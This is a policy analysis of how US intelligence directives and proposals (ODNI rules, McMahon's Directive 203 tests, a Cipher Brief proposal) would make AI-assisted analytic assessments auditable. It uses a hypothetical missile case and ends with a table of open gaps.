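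Each agency audits its own AI, and its own staff must be able to verify the results. The directive does not require an outside checker. Only its rules on managing risk apply to free public AI tools that the agencies have not modified and use on the same terms as everyone else. Most of the directive might therefore not apply if an analyst put an unclassified version of the missile question to a free chatbot, although Directives 203 and 206 would still apply to the finished assessment.

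ODNI may be able to fill some of these gaps without a new law. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* summarises a statute that requires the Director of National Intelligence to set AI policies, including on audit documentation, third-party tools and how to track linked systems when models change.

The 2024 citation standard that covers an AI tool's version, settings and prompt applies both to open-source reports and to analysis that combines secret and public sources, according to a trainer quoted by Federal News Network. Pangea Research explains that when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should also include who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. But under the standard, analysts have to preserve fast-changing sources only if those sources helped shape their conclusions. The analyst would have had no duty to keep a copy of the magazine article,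 even if it disappeared from the web, because it had not helped shape the conclusions.

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, proposed tests for whether an AI tool can meet two of the standards in Directive 203. McMahon is a US government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard. For the rule that separates evidence from assumptions and judgements, he wanted a tool to:

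- cite documents so that an analyst can find the evidence and recreate the finding
- mark exact quotations
- report facts without adding a characterisation unless the user asks for one
- explain the basis for any characterisation
- keep its assumptions consistent, and revise them when new evidence arrives.

His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should report those actions before it labels the driving "evasive". In the missile case, it should report the fuel trucks beside the pad before the inference that Norvia was fuelling a missile.

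To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool's output should include other plausible explanations, their assumptions and the reasons they are weaker than the main judgement. A chat assistant could pass all these tests on its eight documents and still miss the weather satellite, because the tests check what the tool writes and can't detect a document it never received. McMahon presents the tests as the basis for an experiment and gives no results for a particular tool.

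He also drafted an amendment to Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The amendment would settle who is responsible for the missile assessment. But the analyst would not have to write anything down before seeing the model's draft, so an explanation produced a year later could meet the requirement.

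McMahon also saw that analysts may not know where AI entered their evidence. Suppose a machine translated the intercepted message and turned "reminded" into "recalled". The engineers were never called back from leave, but the analyst sees only an ordinary report and has no AI tool to disclose. The amendment deliberately excludes AI that processes data before analysis, so it would not cover the translation. A log would help if the translation system had attached its name and version to the report.

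In May 2026, a writer in The Cipher Brief argued that the tradecraft standards should cover AI data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and that agencies should build the standards into their tools. The writer thinks Directive 505 only partly closes the gap, and accepts that the need for timely answers will conflict with rigour.

The proposal would improve the chat assistant's record considerably, but its value depends on what "data inputs" means. If the term covers only the eight documents the model received, an auditor still won't see the magazine article. An analyst's stated reason for choosing a model can also mislead. The analyst might try three models, keep the one that answers "likely" and write that it performs best on military subjects. An auditor would learn more from a record of all three answers than from that explanation.

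The same writer wants agencies to use AI to test competing explanations on a large scale. For the missile question, software could search the whole archive for evidence of a satellite launch, an engine test or a military exercise. It could save the searches for each explanation, including those that found nothing, which would make analysts less likely to miss the answer because of one low ranking.

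These rules and proposals leave something open for each design choice:

| Choice | Required or proposed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Record at the time | ODNI requires traceable inputs and outputs where practicable, and details of cited AI tools; The Cipher Brief's writer would add data inputs and reasons for choosing a model | When analysts must record their own reasons |
| Who judges | ODNI makes staff accountable; McMahon would require independent judgement | Whether analysts must judge before they see the model's answer |
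| Rejected material | ODNI expects analysts to address significant contrary information | Whether logs must keep rankings, rejected documents and reasons |
| Cited passages | ODNI requires source citations; McMahon would test quotations | Whether a model may add uncited background knowledge |
| Independent checker | ODNI requires agencies to audit their own AI | Whether a different model, person or agency must check an assessment |
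| Model version | ODNI requires a registry and version details in citations | Whether agencies must keep a version they can run |
| Tamper-evident records | None of these rules or proposals requires them | Who should hold proof that a log is unchanged |

Rejected material is the most important omission, because it ranks third and Directive 206's advice against exhaustive source lists seems to discourage agencies from keeping it. But that advice concerns the endnotes readers see, so an agency could keep rejected documents in an internal log and still give the minister a short list.
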